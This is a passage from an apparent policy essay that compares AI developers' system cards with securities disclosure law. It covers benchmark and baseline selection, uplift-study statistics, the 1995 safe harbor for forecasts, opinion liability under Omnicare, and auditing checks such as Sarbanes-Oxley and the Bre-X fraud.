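The evidence is mostly against the innocent explanation that funds change their index to match a new strategy. When Mullally and Rossi compared the added indexes with the ones that best fit each fund's actual investments, the gap grew. Funds with poor results, high fees or sales through brokers were the most likely to switch. Funds that switched attracted $70 million more over the next five years than funds that didn't. It is less certain that switching caused this difference, because a fund that changes its index to attract money may also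 be advertising more.

Norway doesn't formally require funds to report a benchmark, and its fund association only makes recommendations. *Mutual Fund Managers* (2017) found what it calls strong circumstantial evidence of strategic choice there too. The Norwegian and American results don't show how much worse US funds would behave without the rule. In 2022 the SEC narrowed its definition of a broad index, so the required index must now represent the overall stock or bond market in which the fund invests. That removes some of the choice, though a fund may still show a narrower index alongside the required one.

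Mullally and Rossi propose that a fund compare its past returns only with the index it named at the time, though it could still change its index for future returns. This seems a good rule for AI developers as well, because it doesn't require a regulator to decide which baseline is best.

### Comparisons with people

Developers often compare a model with human performance, and no rule prescribes who the humans are. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation and drew from it a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied the checklist to 115 baselines and concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough, and that these faults are serious enough to undermine many claims of "super-human" performance.

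*HumanVQA* (2026) illustrates the second fault more concretely. It audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test how well models understand images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a human score. Only one stated a time limit, and only one other gave the screen resolution. These details can decide the result. A person who sees a detailed map shrunk to fit a laptop screen may be unable to read a label that the model gets at full size. The audit covers a single field, but the missing details are basic, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from other fields. The STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests includes similar information, such as how many people took part and how the tester recruited them.

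A claim can go further than its baseline justifies, even when the baseline is well documented. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline came from members of the general public recruited by ARC Prize, and people who had practiced for a week would presumably have set a higher one.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose baseline is the work of paid professionals. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as animated advertisements and floor plans. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. This is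 a strong baseline because each piece of human work was good enough for somebody to pay for.

Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of these projects. The same month, the research organization Epoch AI tested six models on its own work against a different human standard, that of an Epoch employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met it. A developer could quote the first result and a skeptic the second, and both would be accurate. The index counts separate projects that came with a written brief, while an employer also cares whether someone is reliable from one task to the next.

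### Comparisons with rival models

The 41.3% comes from a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same row lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the entry for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is blank. Out of 240 projects, that is 99 for Fable 5.2, 43 for Fable 5.1, 51 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra is negligible, but Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 49 projects. If the projects are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for that lead is about 12 to 29 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

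Differences in the test setup are harder to rule out. The table doesn't show who ran each model or graded its work, and Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods. For its September card, Anthropic mostly used rivals' published scores but ran some of the tests itself. A rival's published score may come from a different setup, and a developer that tests a rival's model has little reason to search hard for the settings that suit that model.

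The index's history shows how much these choices could matter. The original setup let an AI agent spend up to $30 on each project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two makers, used a limit of $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. The center explained that Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise run out of money before finishing. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. An equal budget and an equal chance to finish are both defensible versions of "the same conditions", and a developer with an expensive model will prefer the second.

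The choice of grader matters even more. The center built an automatic judge and set its threshold using earlier models. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where human graders passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans passed 8.33%. If a developer had used that judge for its own model and copied a rival's human-graded score, its model could have appeared to score two to three times as high as an equally good rival. Scale Labs grades the official results by hand, and there is no sign that Anthropic's table mixes the two methods. Still, readers of any such table need to know that the same kind of grader scored every column.

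Testers also have to decide what to do when a model's safeguards block a task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators handled Fable 5, which refused some requests or passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others counted the refusals and Opus 4.8's answers as part of the product. One evaluator, Artificial Analysis, found that Opus 4.8 was used on about 8% of tasks. A rival testing Fable 5 could choose whichever method gave the lower score and defend it as a measure of either the model alone or the product.

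Anthropic's table is more open than this might suggest. According to its notes, most scores use each model's highest effort setting, but Fable 5.2's result is labeled "high effort", which suggests that it ran below its maximum. Gemini 4 Carbon also beats Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. The table's weakest comparison is on a cybersecurity test, where Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from a different set of tasks, so readers can learn almost nothing from the 15-point difference about which model is stronger. It would be clearer to print the two scores in separate tables.

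### One result, two baselines

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, often a step toward making a weapon. Anthropic uses these studies in its risk assessments but may skip them for models that don't advance the state of the art. In a hypothetical study, a developer gives 150 people the same task and randomly assigns 50 to use the model, 50 to use internet search and 50 to work unaided.

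| Group | Succeeded | Model group's lead | 95% interval for the lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 of 50 (30%) | | | |
| Internet search | 12 of 50 (24%) | 6 points | about −11 to +23 points | 1.25 |
| Unaided | 3 of 50 (6%) | 24 points | about +10 to +38 points | 5 |

The developer can accurately say that its model makes people five times as likely to succeed as they are unaided, or that it has no statistically significant advantage over internet search. A fund always wants to look better than its index, but a developer's preferred baseline depends on the purpose of the claim. It would choose internet search in a chapter on weapons, to make the model look less dangerous, and people working unaided in an advertisement for a tutoring product, to make it look more helpful.

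The standard error of the model's 6-point lead over search is √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50), or about 8.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 17 points on either side of the lead. The study is therefore consistent with a model that makes people somewhat worse at the task and with one that nearly doubles their success rate, from 24% to 47%. "No significant advantage" would be a poor summary, because many readers will take it to mean "no advantage".

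A small study is very likely to produce the reassuring sentence. If the true advantage over search were 6 points, a study with 50 people per group would detect it only about one time in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need roughly 850 people per group. A developer can't always afford a study that large, but it can report the confidence interval at no extra cost.

For a decision about releasing the model, search is usually the better baseline, since anyone who might misuse the model already has the internet. The unaided group helps show whether the task is hard enough to represent a real obstacle. If 25% of people succeeded without help, the task would be too easy. The developer should report both comparisons and the number of people who succeeded in each group.

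A third baseline is the best model already available. This makes sense because a new model adds little danger if an attacker can download something just as good, but it allows risk to rise in small steps. Suppose four successive models raise the success rate from the search group's 24% to 30%, 36%, 42% and 48%. Each developer compares its model with the one before, finds a 6-point gain and truthfully reports that the gain isn't statistically significant. Together the four releases double the success rate, which a comparison between the last model and the original search group would reveal even with 50 people per group.

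### Which comparisons could a rule require?

The easiest rules would cover comparisons that a developer has already made. A developer that reports a model's lead over one group in an uplift study could be required to report its lead over every other group at least as prominently, much as an investment adviser must show net returns beside gross. If it advertises a score on part of a benchmark, it could be required to give the score on the whole benchmark too. If it used a different baseline for its previous model, it could be required to report the new model's results against both. These rules would add almost no work and would not need an official baseline.

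How long a developer should keep reporting the old baseline is a matter of judgment. One year is too short for funds, because changing the index can change the comparison for a ten-year record. For AI, counting releases makes more sense than counting years, since a developer can release several models in one year. Keeping the old baseline for the next three models would be a reasonable start.

Requiring a particular baseline is harder. The SEC requires funds to show a certain kind of stock index, and private companies such as S&P build and update these indexes. A similar division could work for AI, with a regulator requiring a human or search baseline and the benchmark's maintainer supplying it. Then nobody would need to recruit people separately for every model. Replacing the work behind the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, which was worth $143,991 in total, would be a large expense for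 an academic group but a very small one for a company that trains frontier models.

Weapons tests don't have a public maintainer who could do this. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would be the natural choice, because it could keep the tasks secret and use the same search group for every developer's model. It would have to set how much time people in the group get, what training they have, what they are paid, and whether they may read the AI-written answers that search engines now display. The last choice could matter most, because people who read those answers are getting some help from AI.

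Rival models are the least suitable baseline for a fixed rule. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which made the OpenAI model in Anthropic's table out of date. A rule that named the required rivals would need constant revision, and letting developers name them would encourage the behavior that Sensoy found in funds. A more modest rule could require developers that choose to include rivals to state each model's version, the test date, who ran the test and who graded it, and to put scores from different tasks in separate rows.

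Human and search baselines also become outdated, though more slowly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, measured against the same freelancers' work. Freelancers can use AI too, so a client hiring one today may get better work than the index's examples, or the same work for less money. Calling a system "as good as a professional" increasingly compares it with professionals as they were when the projects were collected.

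Stock indexes replace companies under published rules, and each period's return is calculated from the companies in the index at the time. An AI baseline could be updated similarly if the maintainer measured the old and new versions side by side before dropping the old one. In the invented uplift study, suppose the institute repeats the search test two years later and the success rate has risen from 24% to 33% because search engines have improved. A new model with a 36% success rate is 12 points above the old baseline and 3 points above the new one. The 3 points are an estimate of what the model adds for someone who already has today's search engines. The 12 points also include what search engines have added since the first test, which a biosecurity official would need to know even if no single developer was responsible for it.

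## How does the law treat forecasts, and what would a safe harbor do for safety claims?

A baseline helps readers judge results that a developer already has. System cards also contain predictions that nobody can check when the card is published, such as whether safeguards will hold after release or how dangerous the next model might be. US securities law gives honest forecasts extra protection because investors benefit from hearing what managers expect.

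The SEC used to keep projections out of filed documents. Burton (1973), then the agency's chief accountant, described the policy as nearly forty years old. The staff applied it, although it was never a written rule. The SEC now encourages companies to publish projections, subject to conditions.

### The 1995 safe harbor

By the 1990s, companies were complaining about suits for "fraud by hindsight". A company would miss its growth forecast, its share price would fall, and lawyers would sue, claiming that managers must have known the forecast was wrong. Critics quoted in the SEC's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997) argued that companies settled even weak cases because handing over internal documents cost so much. Congress responded by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 over President Clinton's veto.

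The Act's safe harbor, in the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, gives a company two main ways to defeat a suit over a forecast:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the outcome differ materially.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker had actual knowledge that the forecast was false or misleading. When the speaker is a company, an executive officer must have made or approved the forecast with that knowledge.

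A forecast is protected if it passes either test. Suppose a company predicts 20% growth while its finance chief privately expects 5%. If the warnings are good enough, the company can win without the court considering what the finance chief believed. Congress intended this, and in a conference report passage quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, it told courts to examine only the warnings under the first test, not the speaker's state of mind. The second test is also lenient, because recklessness can support an ordinary Rule 10b-5 claim but not a claim over a protected forecast.

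Much of the first test's value to companies is that a judge can often apply it before they have to hand over documents. In 2004, the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, made this harder. It held in *Asher* that, unless the warnings named the risk that later occurred, a judge may need to see internal documents to decide whether they were adequate. Some commentators predicted that companies would publish fewer forecasts, but about two years later the law firm Paul Weiss reported that fears of the safe harbor's demise had not come true.

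The safe harbor covers only companies that already report to the SEC, so private AI developers are outside it. It also excludes initial public offerings, so it doesn't cover forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Forecasts inside GAAP financial statements get no protection, and neither do most forecasts by a company that a court or regulator has ordered in the past three years to stop violating anti-fraud law. The U.S. Code's *§ 77z–2* sets out a matching safe harbor for suits under the 1933 Act. Both safe harbors apply only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own case.

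### Warnings that don't change

*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows how specific a warning has to be. In May 2001, American Express reported a $182 million quarterly loss on high-yield debt (loans to riskier borrowers) and said it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower". Managers had already heard that the portfolio was deteriorating, though not by how much. About two months later, after an internal review, the company announced losses of about $826 million.

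American Express had warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could lead to further losses. According to Day Pitney's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Sets Safe Harbor Guidance and Exacting Test* (2010), the judges found this too vague. A warning that the portfolio will lose money if it deteriorates gives investors almost no information. The company had also used the same wording for five months while the problem changed.

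American Express's warning was too stale and vague to support one of its two defenses, but the company won on the other. The judges called it a close case and decided that the investors hadn't alleged enough facts to show actual knowledge. Managers had started the review immediately, and the company had published the bad news promptly.

A system card could easily have the same fault. Suppose a developer writes "our tests may underestimate dangerous capabilities" in five cards in a row. Before the fifth, its staff discover that better prompts raise the model's score on a weapons test by 20 points. The unchanged sentence now presents a known problem as a possibility. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Janvier, 2026) cites a 2015 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that a warning isn't meaningful if the risk has already materialized.

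### A false fact inside a forecast

Quality Systems sold record-keeping software to doctors. In 2011 and 2012 its executives predicted rapid growth and backed their predictions with claims about the sales "pipeline", meaning the deals they expected to close. In January 2012 the chief executive told analysts that the pipeline "continues to build to record levels", and the next month he sold 87% of his shares. In July the company reported that quarterly earnings per share had fallen 19%, and its share price dropped by about a third. Investors sued, alleging that the executives had made these claims while they had real-time data showing that sales were declining because the market was saturated.

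In *In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed. Judge William Fletcher held that the claims about the pipeline were statements of present fact. He also held, as five other appeals courts already had, that a company can't protect such a statement by combining it with a forecast.

Fletcher also removed protection from the forecasts that relied on the pipeline claims. The company's standard slide of warnings ran to 372 words and listed 18 factors that could upset its predictions. None of them was that the pipeline claims might be untrue, and Fletcher thought almost nothing short of admitting it would have been adequate. But for two forecasts that executives had made without any claim about the pipeline, he found the same slide sufficient. (He assumed that the audience had actually seen it, which the investors disputed.)

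King and colleagues, who defend companies in such suits, advise them to put facts and forecasts in separate sentences. That would make a system card easier to read, but it wouldn't have helped Quality Systems, whose executives often did so already. Their forecasts lost protection because the facts supporting them were allegedly false.

### What makes a forecast reasonable

A company can satisfy the safe harbor with a poor forecast. Item 10(b) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's policy on projections in filings, describes how to make a better one. WilmerHale's *SEC Updates Guidance on Use of Projections in SEC Filings* reprints the version the SEC adopted in January 2024. Under this policy, managers should have a reasonable basis for a projection and give either the figure they consider most probable or the most reasonable range, which shouldn't be so wide that it is meaningless. If the projection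 relies on past results, the company should show those results at least as prominently as the projection.

Companies also shouldn't project only the favorable items. The SEC considers it generally misleading to forecast sales without some measure of profit, since a company can increase its sales by selling at a loss. A developer would do something similar if it predicted that its next model would resist more attacks but left out the large increase it expects in the model's hacking ability.

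The law is less clear about forecasts that go out of date. The 1995 Act imposes no duty to update them. Under Item 10(b) (*17 C.F.R. Subpart 229.1*), a company's responsibility to disclose material facts promptly "may extend" to cases where managers know that an earlier projection has lost its reasonable basis. AI developers release models so often that a safety forecast could lose its basis within weeks.

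### Opinions about the present

Many of the most important sentences in a system card are opinions about the model as it is now, not forecasts. The US Supreme Court considered statements of opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under the 1933 Act.

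Justice Kagan held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability in three ways. The speaker may not hold it. It may contain a false fact, as in "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution because we use a patented technology" when there is no such patent. Or the speaker may leave out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

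Kagan's examples of the last kind involve lawyers. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, the sentence could mislead investors even if the managers sincerely believe it. If one junior lawyer had doubts but six senior colleagues approved, the company can omit those doubts, because readers don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. The Court was interpreting the 1933 Act in *Omnicare*, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

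### Five sentences from an invented system card

The table assumes that the developer's shares are publicly traded and that investors read its system card. All five sentences in the table are invented, and the last column is a prediction.

| Sentence | Type | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refused 97% of the harmful requests in our test." | Present fact | No safe harbor. The half-truth rule applies in full. |
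| "We do not believe this model crosses the threshold." | Opinion | Lawful if the developer is sincere and has done the checking that readers would expect. |
| "We believe the model is safe to release because outside experts found no serious problems." | Opinion containing a fact | The developer can be wrong about safety but not about what the experts found. |
| "The next model may cross the threshold." | Forecast | Probably protected, unless the next model already exists and has crossed it. |
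| "Our filters already block nearly all misuse, so we expect harm to remain rare." | Mixed statement | No safe harbor for the claim about the filters. If the developer knows it is false, the forecast probably loses protection too. |

Adding "we do not believe" gives a developer only limited protection. If it hasn't seriously tested the model's weapons capabilities, it is like the company that never consulted a lawyer. If a government institute has told it that the model does cross the threshold, it is like the company that ignored its lawyers. One dissenter among seven internal reviewers probably wouldn't matter, but three would make the case harder, especially if they knew the most biology.

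Kagan wrote that investors also consider an industry's customs. If most developers run a study with human participants before making a claim like this, readers may assume that any developer making it has done so too. The same claim could therefore become riskier over time for a developer that tests less than its competitors. It helps to admit doubt openly, as Anthropic did about Mythos 5.1, but readers would still assume that the developer had done the tests.

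The statement "the next model may cross the threshold" is nearly impossible to disprove, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. It can still mislead, mainly because developers often have a stronger model in testing when they publish a card. If that model has already crossed the threshold, the statement misleads in the same way as a warning that a risk might occur when it already has.

The 1995 safe harbor may not cover this sentence. The Act's definition of a forward-looking statement includes financial projections, statements about future economic performance, and management's plans and objectives, including those for products. "We plan to add stronger filters before releasing the next model" easily fits that definition. A prediction about what a model will be able to do is neither a plan nor a financial figure, although a court might accept it as part of the developer's product plans.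 The SEC can add other kinds of projection by rule.

### Does protection make companies say more?

The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001), which studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the 1995 Act, more of these companies issued sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if the Act caused it. Forecast errors did not change significantly.

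A press release from Stanford Business School (1998) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Most of the increase came from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. Managers also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges, and were no more optimistic than before.

The study is fairly persuasive because it compares companies by lawsuit risk, and a strong economy alone would not obviously have affected the riskiest companies most. But it covers only a short period, and the high-technology industry had supported the Act and may have been unusually eager to use it. The pattern of good and bad news is also a little worrying, because if AI developers behaved the same way, readers would hear about safety improvements early and new dangers late.

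The SEC's staff reached the opposite conclusion in April 1997. They reported that companies had been reluctant to provide much more forward-looking information, mainly because no court had yet explained what made a warning "meaningful" and because state law might not protect the same statements. The staff relied on conversations with companies and a review of filings, and they called their conclusions tentative. Johnson and colleagues counted forecasts before and after the Act, which is a better method, so they are probably right about the direction of the change.

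*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 suits over disclosure that investors filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies gave investors less information than before, despite the 1995 Act's protections. But lawsuits usually follow bad news, and a company in trouble may stop forecasting because its future has become harder to predict.

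These findings may not apply well to AI safety. Investors and analysts ask for earnings forecasts, and managers want to supply them when the news is good. The safe harbor reduced the legal risk of something companies already had a reason to do. A developer gains much less from announcing a 15% chance that its next model could help someone build a weapon, so legal protection alone would probably have a smaller effect.

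### How warnings became boilerplate

The first test in the safe harbor gives companies a reason to list risks, and they now list many. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, the text of a February 2026 speech, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins recalls voting in 2005 to require risk factors in annual and quarterly reports. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". On average, the section is now one of the longest in an annual report.

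In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary from any company whose risk factors ran past 15 pages, hoping that companies would shorten the section to avoid the extra work. The attempt failed. Some companies may have shortened the section, but many more kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

Atkins wants to change these rules, so he isn't neutral. The growth also doesn't prove that the safe harbor was responsible, since long warnings are useful in other kinds of lawsuit too. But lawyers have a clear incentive to list more risks, because omitting one that materializes may lose the company a defense, while including one that doesn't only adds a few lines of text.

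### The 2026 dispute over disclosure

In the same speech, Atkins suggested two remedies. One is a published list of risks that affect most companies, such as natural disasters, which a company could refer to instead of writing its own. The other is a rule that a company wouldn't make a material omission by leaving out the effects of a widely publicized event that was likely to affect most companies. The first would suit system cards well. Every developer could refer to a shared list of the general limits of AI testing and use its own card for the limits of its own tests.

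The SEC's formal proposals go much further. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $2 billion could omit risk factors from their annual and quarterly reports and would no longer need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls (WilmerHale, 2026). In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, released with the proposals on May 19, 2026, Atkins notes that 81% of public companies would qualify for lighter rules, up from the 52% that get some relief now. The companies still subject to the full rules account for about 93.5% of total public float. He argues that simpler rules will persuade more companies to list their shares, which would let ordinary savers invest in them earlier.

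The 93.5% figure is less reassuring about AI developers than about small companies. Under the proposal, a company would face the full requirements only after reporting to the SEC for at least five years, whatever its size. An AI developer that listed its shares in 2027 could therefore leave risk factors out of its annual reports until about 2032, even if it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. It might still include some, because it would need meaningful warnings to use the first test in the safe harbor.

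On October 30, 2026, opponents wrote to Atkins and asked the SEC to rescind its proposals. They cited research linking fuller disclosure to more active trading and larger stock markets. They argued that companies stay private because raising private money has become too easy, not because public companies must disclose too much. As evidence, they cited the amounts companies raised through the most common exemptions from registration, which grew from $588 billion in 2009 to nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025.

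The growth in private fundraising doesn't settle the argument, because it would also occur if companies were avoiding burdensome public rules, as Atkins believes. The opponents have a stronger point about what investors would lose, since letting most companies drop the risk factor section from their regular reports would remove the useful warnings along with the boilerplate. A shared list would directly address Atkins's complaint that risk factors are too long and too generic.

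### Should risk forecasts in system cards have a safe harbor?

The main argument for a safe harbor is that forecasts are among the most useful things a developer could publish. A government deciding whether to prepare for a more dangerous model needs to hear about it before the model exists. At present, if a developer publishes a 15% estimate and the danger materializes, critics can quote the estimate against it, a risk the developer could avoid by publishing nothing. Pao and colleagues predict that legal risk will push companies toward vaguer language, and their prediction applies at least as strongly to forecasts as to test results.

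The most basic of several arguments against a safe harbor is that it helps only developers who might otherwise be liable. Few laws currently make a developer liable for a bad safety forecast, and some that could apply are already lenient. California's AI transparency law, for example, has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Without more liability, a new safe harbor would give developers little reason to publish anything.

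Warnings also protect people harmed by AI models less than they protect investors. An investor who reads a specific warning can pay less for the shares or decide not to buy them, but most people a model harms have no such choice. Good warnings are a much better reason to excuse a developer when the person harmed is the one it warned.

The 1995 version would also protect some forecasts that the developer doesn't believe. That may be tolerable for earnings forecasts, because investors will know within a year whether the company hit its target, but it is much harder to defend for a prediction that safeguards will prevent a catastrophe. Developers would also have a reason to rewrite facts as forecasts. A developer could change "our filters block 99% of attacks," which must be true today, to "we expect our filters to block 99% of attacks," which might qualify for protection.

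I think these objections defeat a direct copy of the 1995 safe harbor but not every possible version.

### A stricter version, tested on examples

A safe harbor for system cards could protect a forecast only if the developer believed it, explained its method, named the main uncertainties, and later published how the forecast compared with the outcome. A hypothetical forecast that meets the first three conditions might read: "We estimate a 10% chance that our next model will cross the weapons threshold. We extrapolated from the scores of our last four models. Our main uncertainty is that the test has only 40 tasks and may miss skills that matter in a laboratory."

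| Case | 1995 safe harbor | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast, specific uncertainties, wrong outcome | Protected | Protected |
| Specific warnings, but managers don't believe the forecast | Probably protected | Not protected |
| Honest forecast with vague warnings, as in *Slayton* | Protected, because investors can't prove actual knowledge | Not protected |
| Forecast that relies on a test result managers know is false | Not protected | Not protected |
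| Developer never reports how the forecast turned out | Protected | Protection ends |

Losing protection wouldn't make a developer liable. Whoever sued would still have to prove the rest of the case.

The stricter version does better on the second and third rows, but it could make lawsuits more expensive. A court may need managers' emails to find out whether they believed a forecast, and Congress wrote the 1995 Act partly to spare companies that expense. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping a dated record of the forecast it used for its own release decision. If the published estimate was 10% and the internal one was 40%, a court could see the discrepancy without reading many emails.

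The last row has a timing problem because someone may sue before the comparison is due. A workable rule would protect the forecast until a deadline, such as the release of the next model or one year later, whichever came first. A developer that hadn't published the comparison by then would lose protection for that forecast and for new ones until it did. Developers would also have to list all their forecasts together, so that they couldn't report only the successful ones.

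Comparing a single forecast with its outcome reveals very little. If a developer gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the developer may have been careless or merely unlucky. If the estimates are right and the events are independent, the probability that at least two of five such events happen is about 8%, and the probability that at least six of 20 happen is about 1%. Six of 20 would therefore be good evidence that the developer underestimates risk. But forecast events about one model aren't independent, since a single improvement in training could cause several of them at once.

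Forecasts of scores would provide evidence faster. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will score between 50% and 60% on a hacking test, and the model scores 78%. Readers learn from that one result that the developer's method missed something large. A statement about what the model "may" do would have taught them nothing, even if it were correct. Item 10(b)'s warning about meaninglessly wide ranges would apply here too, because a prediction of 20% to 90% is almost certain to be right.

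Developers also have some control over the outcome they forecast, which is less of a problem with the weather or an election. A developer that predicted its next model wouldn't cross a threshold has a reason to test that model less thoroughly, or to change the test. The forecast should therefore name the test and the scoring rule, and the developer should use both on the new model even if it has since built a better test. For the most dangerous capabilities, someone outside the company should run the test.

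Even this version would not solve the liability problem for private developers. For developers that report to the SEC, the agency could try it without a new act of Congress, because the 1995 Act allows it to create further exemptions for forward-looking information when they serve the public interest and protect investors. Such a rule would limit investors' claims under the 1934 Act but would not affect claims by people the model had harmed.

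## Who checks the numbers before they are published?

Companies' accounts go through several checks before and after investors see them. Congress strengthened most of these checks in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. In AI, outside organizations test some models before release, but they mostly produce their own numbers and much more rarely check the developer's.

### The checks behind a company's accounts

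Suppose a company records a $10 million sale on December 30, the day before its financial year ends, even though the customer can still cancel. The sale probably shouldn't count towards that year's revenue.

The company's internal controls should catch the mistake first. These are routine procedures for preventing and finding errors, such as having someone outside the sales team compare each large sale with the signed contract. Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess these controls every year. According to GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, the company's auditor must also attest to the managers' assessment, though certain smaller and newer companies are exempt. In 2013 GAO found that exempt companies corrected their published accounts more often than companies with the attestation. This is consistent with attestation helping, but exempt companies tend to be smaller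 and might make more mistakes anyway.

The chief executive and finance chief then sign a certification required by Section 302, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or half-truth, and that the financial information "fairly presents" the company's condition. The SEC has said that fair presentation means more than following GAAP, so officers shouldn't sign accounts that comply with GAAP but still mislead. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide to the certifications, advises officers to be ready to explain why they believe each statement in the report.

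Section 906 adds criminal penalties, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

Prosecutors can find these penalties hard to use. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial over a Sarbanes-Oxley certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty in connection with a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The main benefit of certification may be that executives ask more questions before they sign, but that effect is hard to measure.

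An independent accounting firm audits the annual accounts. It might ask the customer directly whether the December sale is final, then check a sample of other sales. If 5% of the company's sales records are wrong, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 45%. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the 2002 Act, sets standards for these audits, inspects the firms and can punish them.

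The SEC's staff must also review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If the December sale made revenue jump, they might send a comment letter asking when the customer could cancel. They later publish the letter and the company's reply. For a prospectus, this exchange happens before the shares go on sale, but for an annual report it happens after investors have read the numbers.

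Companies also attach a machine-readable tag to each figure in their financial statements. The tag on a revenue figure identifies the item, the period and the currency, so software can collect the same line from thousands of filings. A company with an unusual item can create its own tag, which makes comparison harder. US auditors don't have to check the tags.

| Check on company accounts | Nearest equivalent for a system card |
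|---|---|
| Internal controls | The developer's own review, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI corrected the health scores from its misconfigured test only after publishing them. |
| Officers' certification | Normally none. A card appears in the company's name. |
| Independent audit | Tests by outside bodies such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, with access that the developer grants |
| Public overseer of auditors | None |
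| Comment letters | Informal criticism, such as the grades that Reed and colleagues sent to three developers for comment |
| Machine-readable tags | None in general use, though the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues could supply a format |

### What auditors leave out

The auditor's opinion applies only to the financial statements and their notes, and Item 10(e) bars non-GAAP measures from both. Most adjusted earnings figures are therefore unaudited in the US (IFRS 18 will change this for some companies elsewhere). Most operating statistics, such as subscriber numbers, are also unaudited. Auditors read the rest of the annual report for conflicts with the financial statements, but earnings releases don't get even that check, and companies often publish them before the audit is finished.

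Almost everything in a system card resembles these unaudited figures. An attack success rate, for example, is an operating statistic that the developer defined. An auditor can check revenue against GAAP, but it could check a private safety test only against the developer's own description of what it did.

That would still be useful. An outsider could regrade 60 randomly chosen saved transcripts by hand, and would very probably notice if the developer's automatic grader was wrong 5% of the time. The check would cost little because nobody would need to run the model again.

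### Bre-X and the people who sign gold estimates

Mining companies have a problem closer to an AI developer's, because nobody can see how much gold is underground. A company drills holes, sends the rock to a laboratory and uses the results to estimate how much gold is there.

In 1993 Bre-X Minerals, a small Canadian company, began exploring a site called Busang in Indonesia. By early 1997 its published estimate had reached about 71 million ounces of gold, and at the peak investors valued the company at around C$6 billion. Someone had been adding gold to the crushed rock before it reached the laboratory. The laboratory measured the samples it received, and an outside engineering firm calculated the estimates from those measurements, so two sets of independent experts helped produce a worthless number. Bre-X had also crushed almost all of each drill core instead of keeping half, as was usual,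 which left very little to retest.

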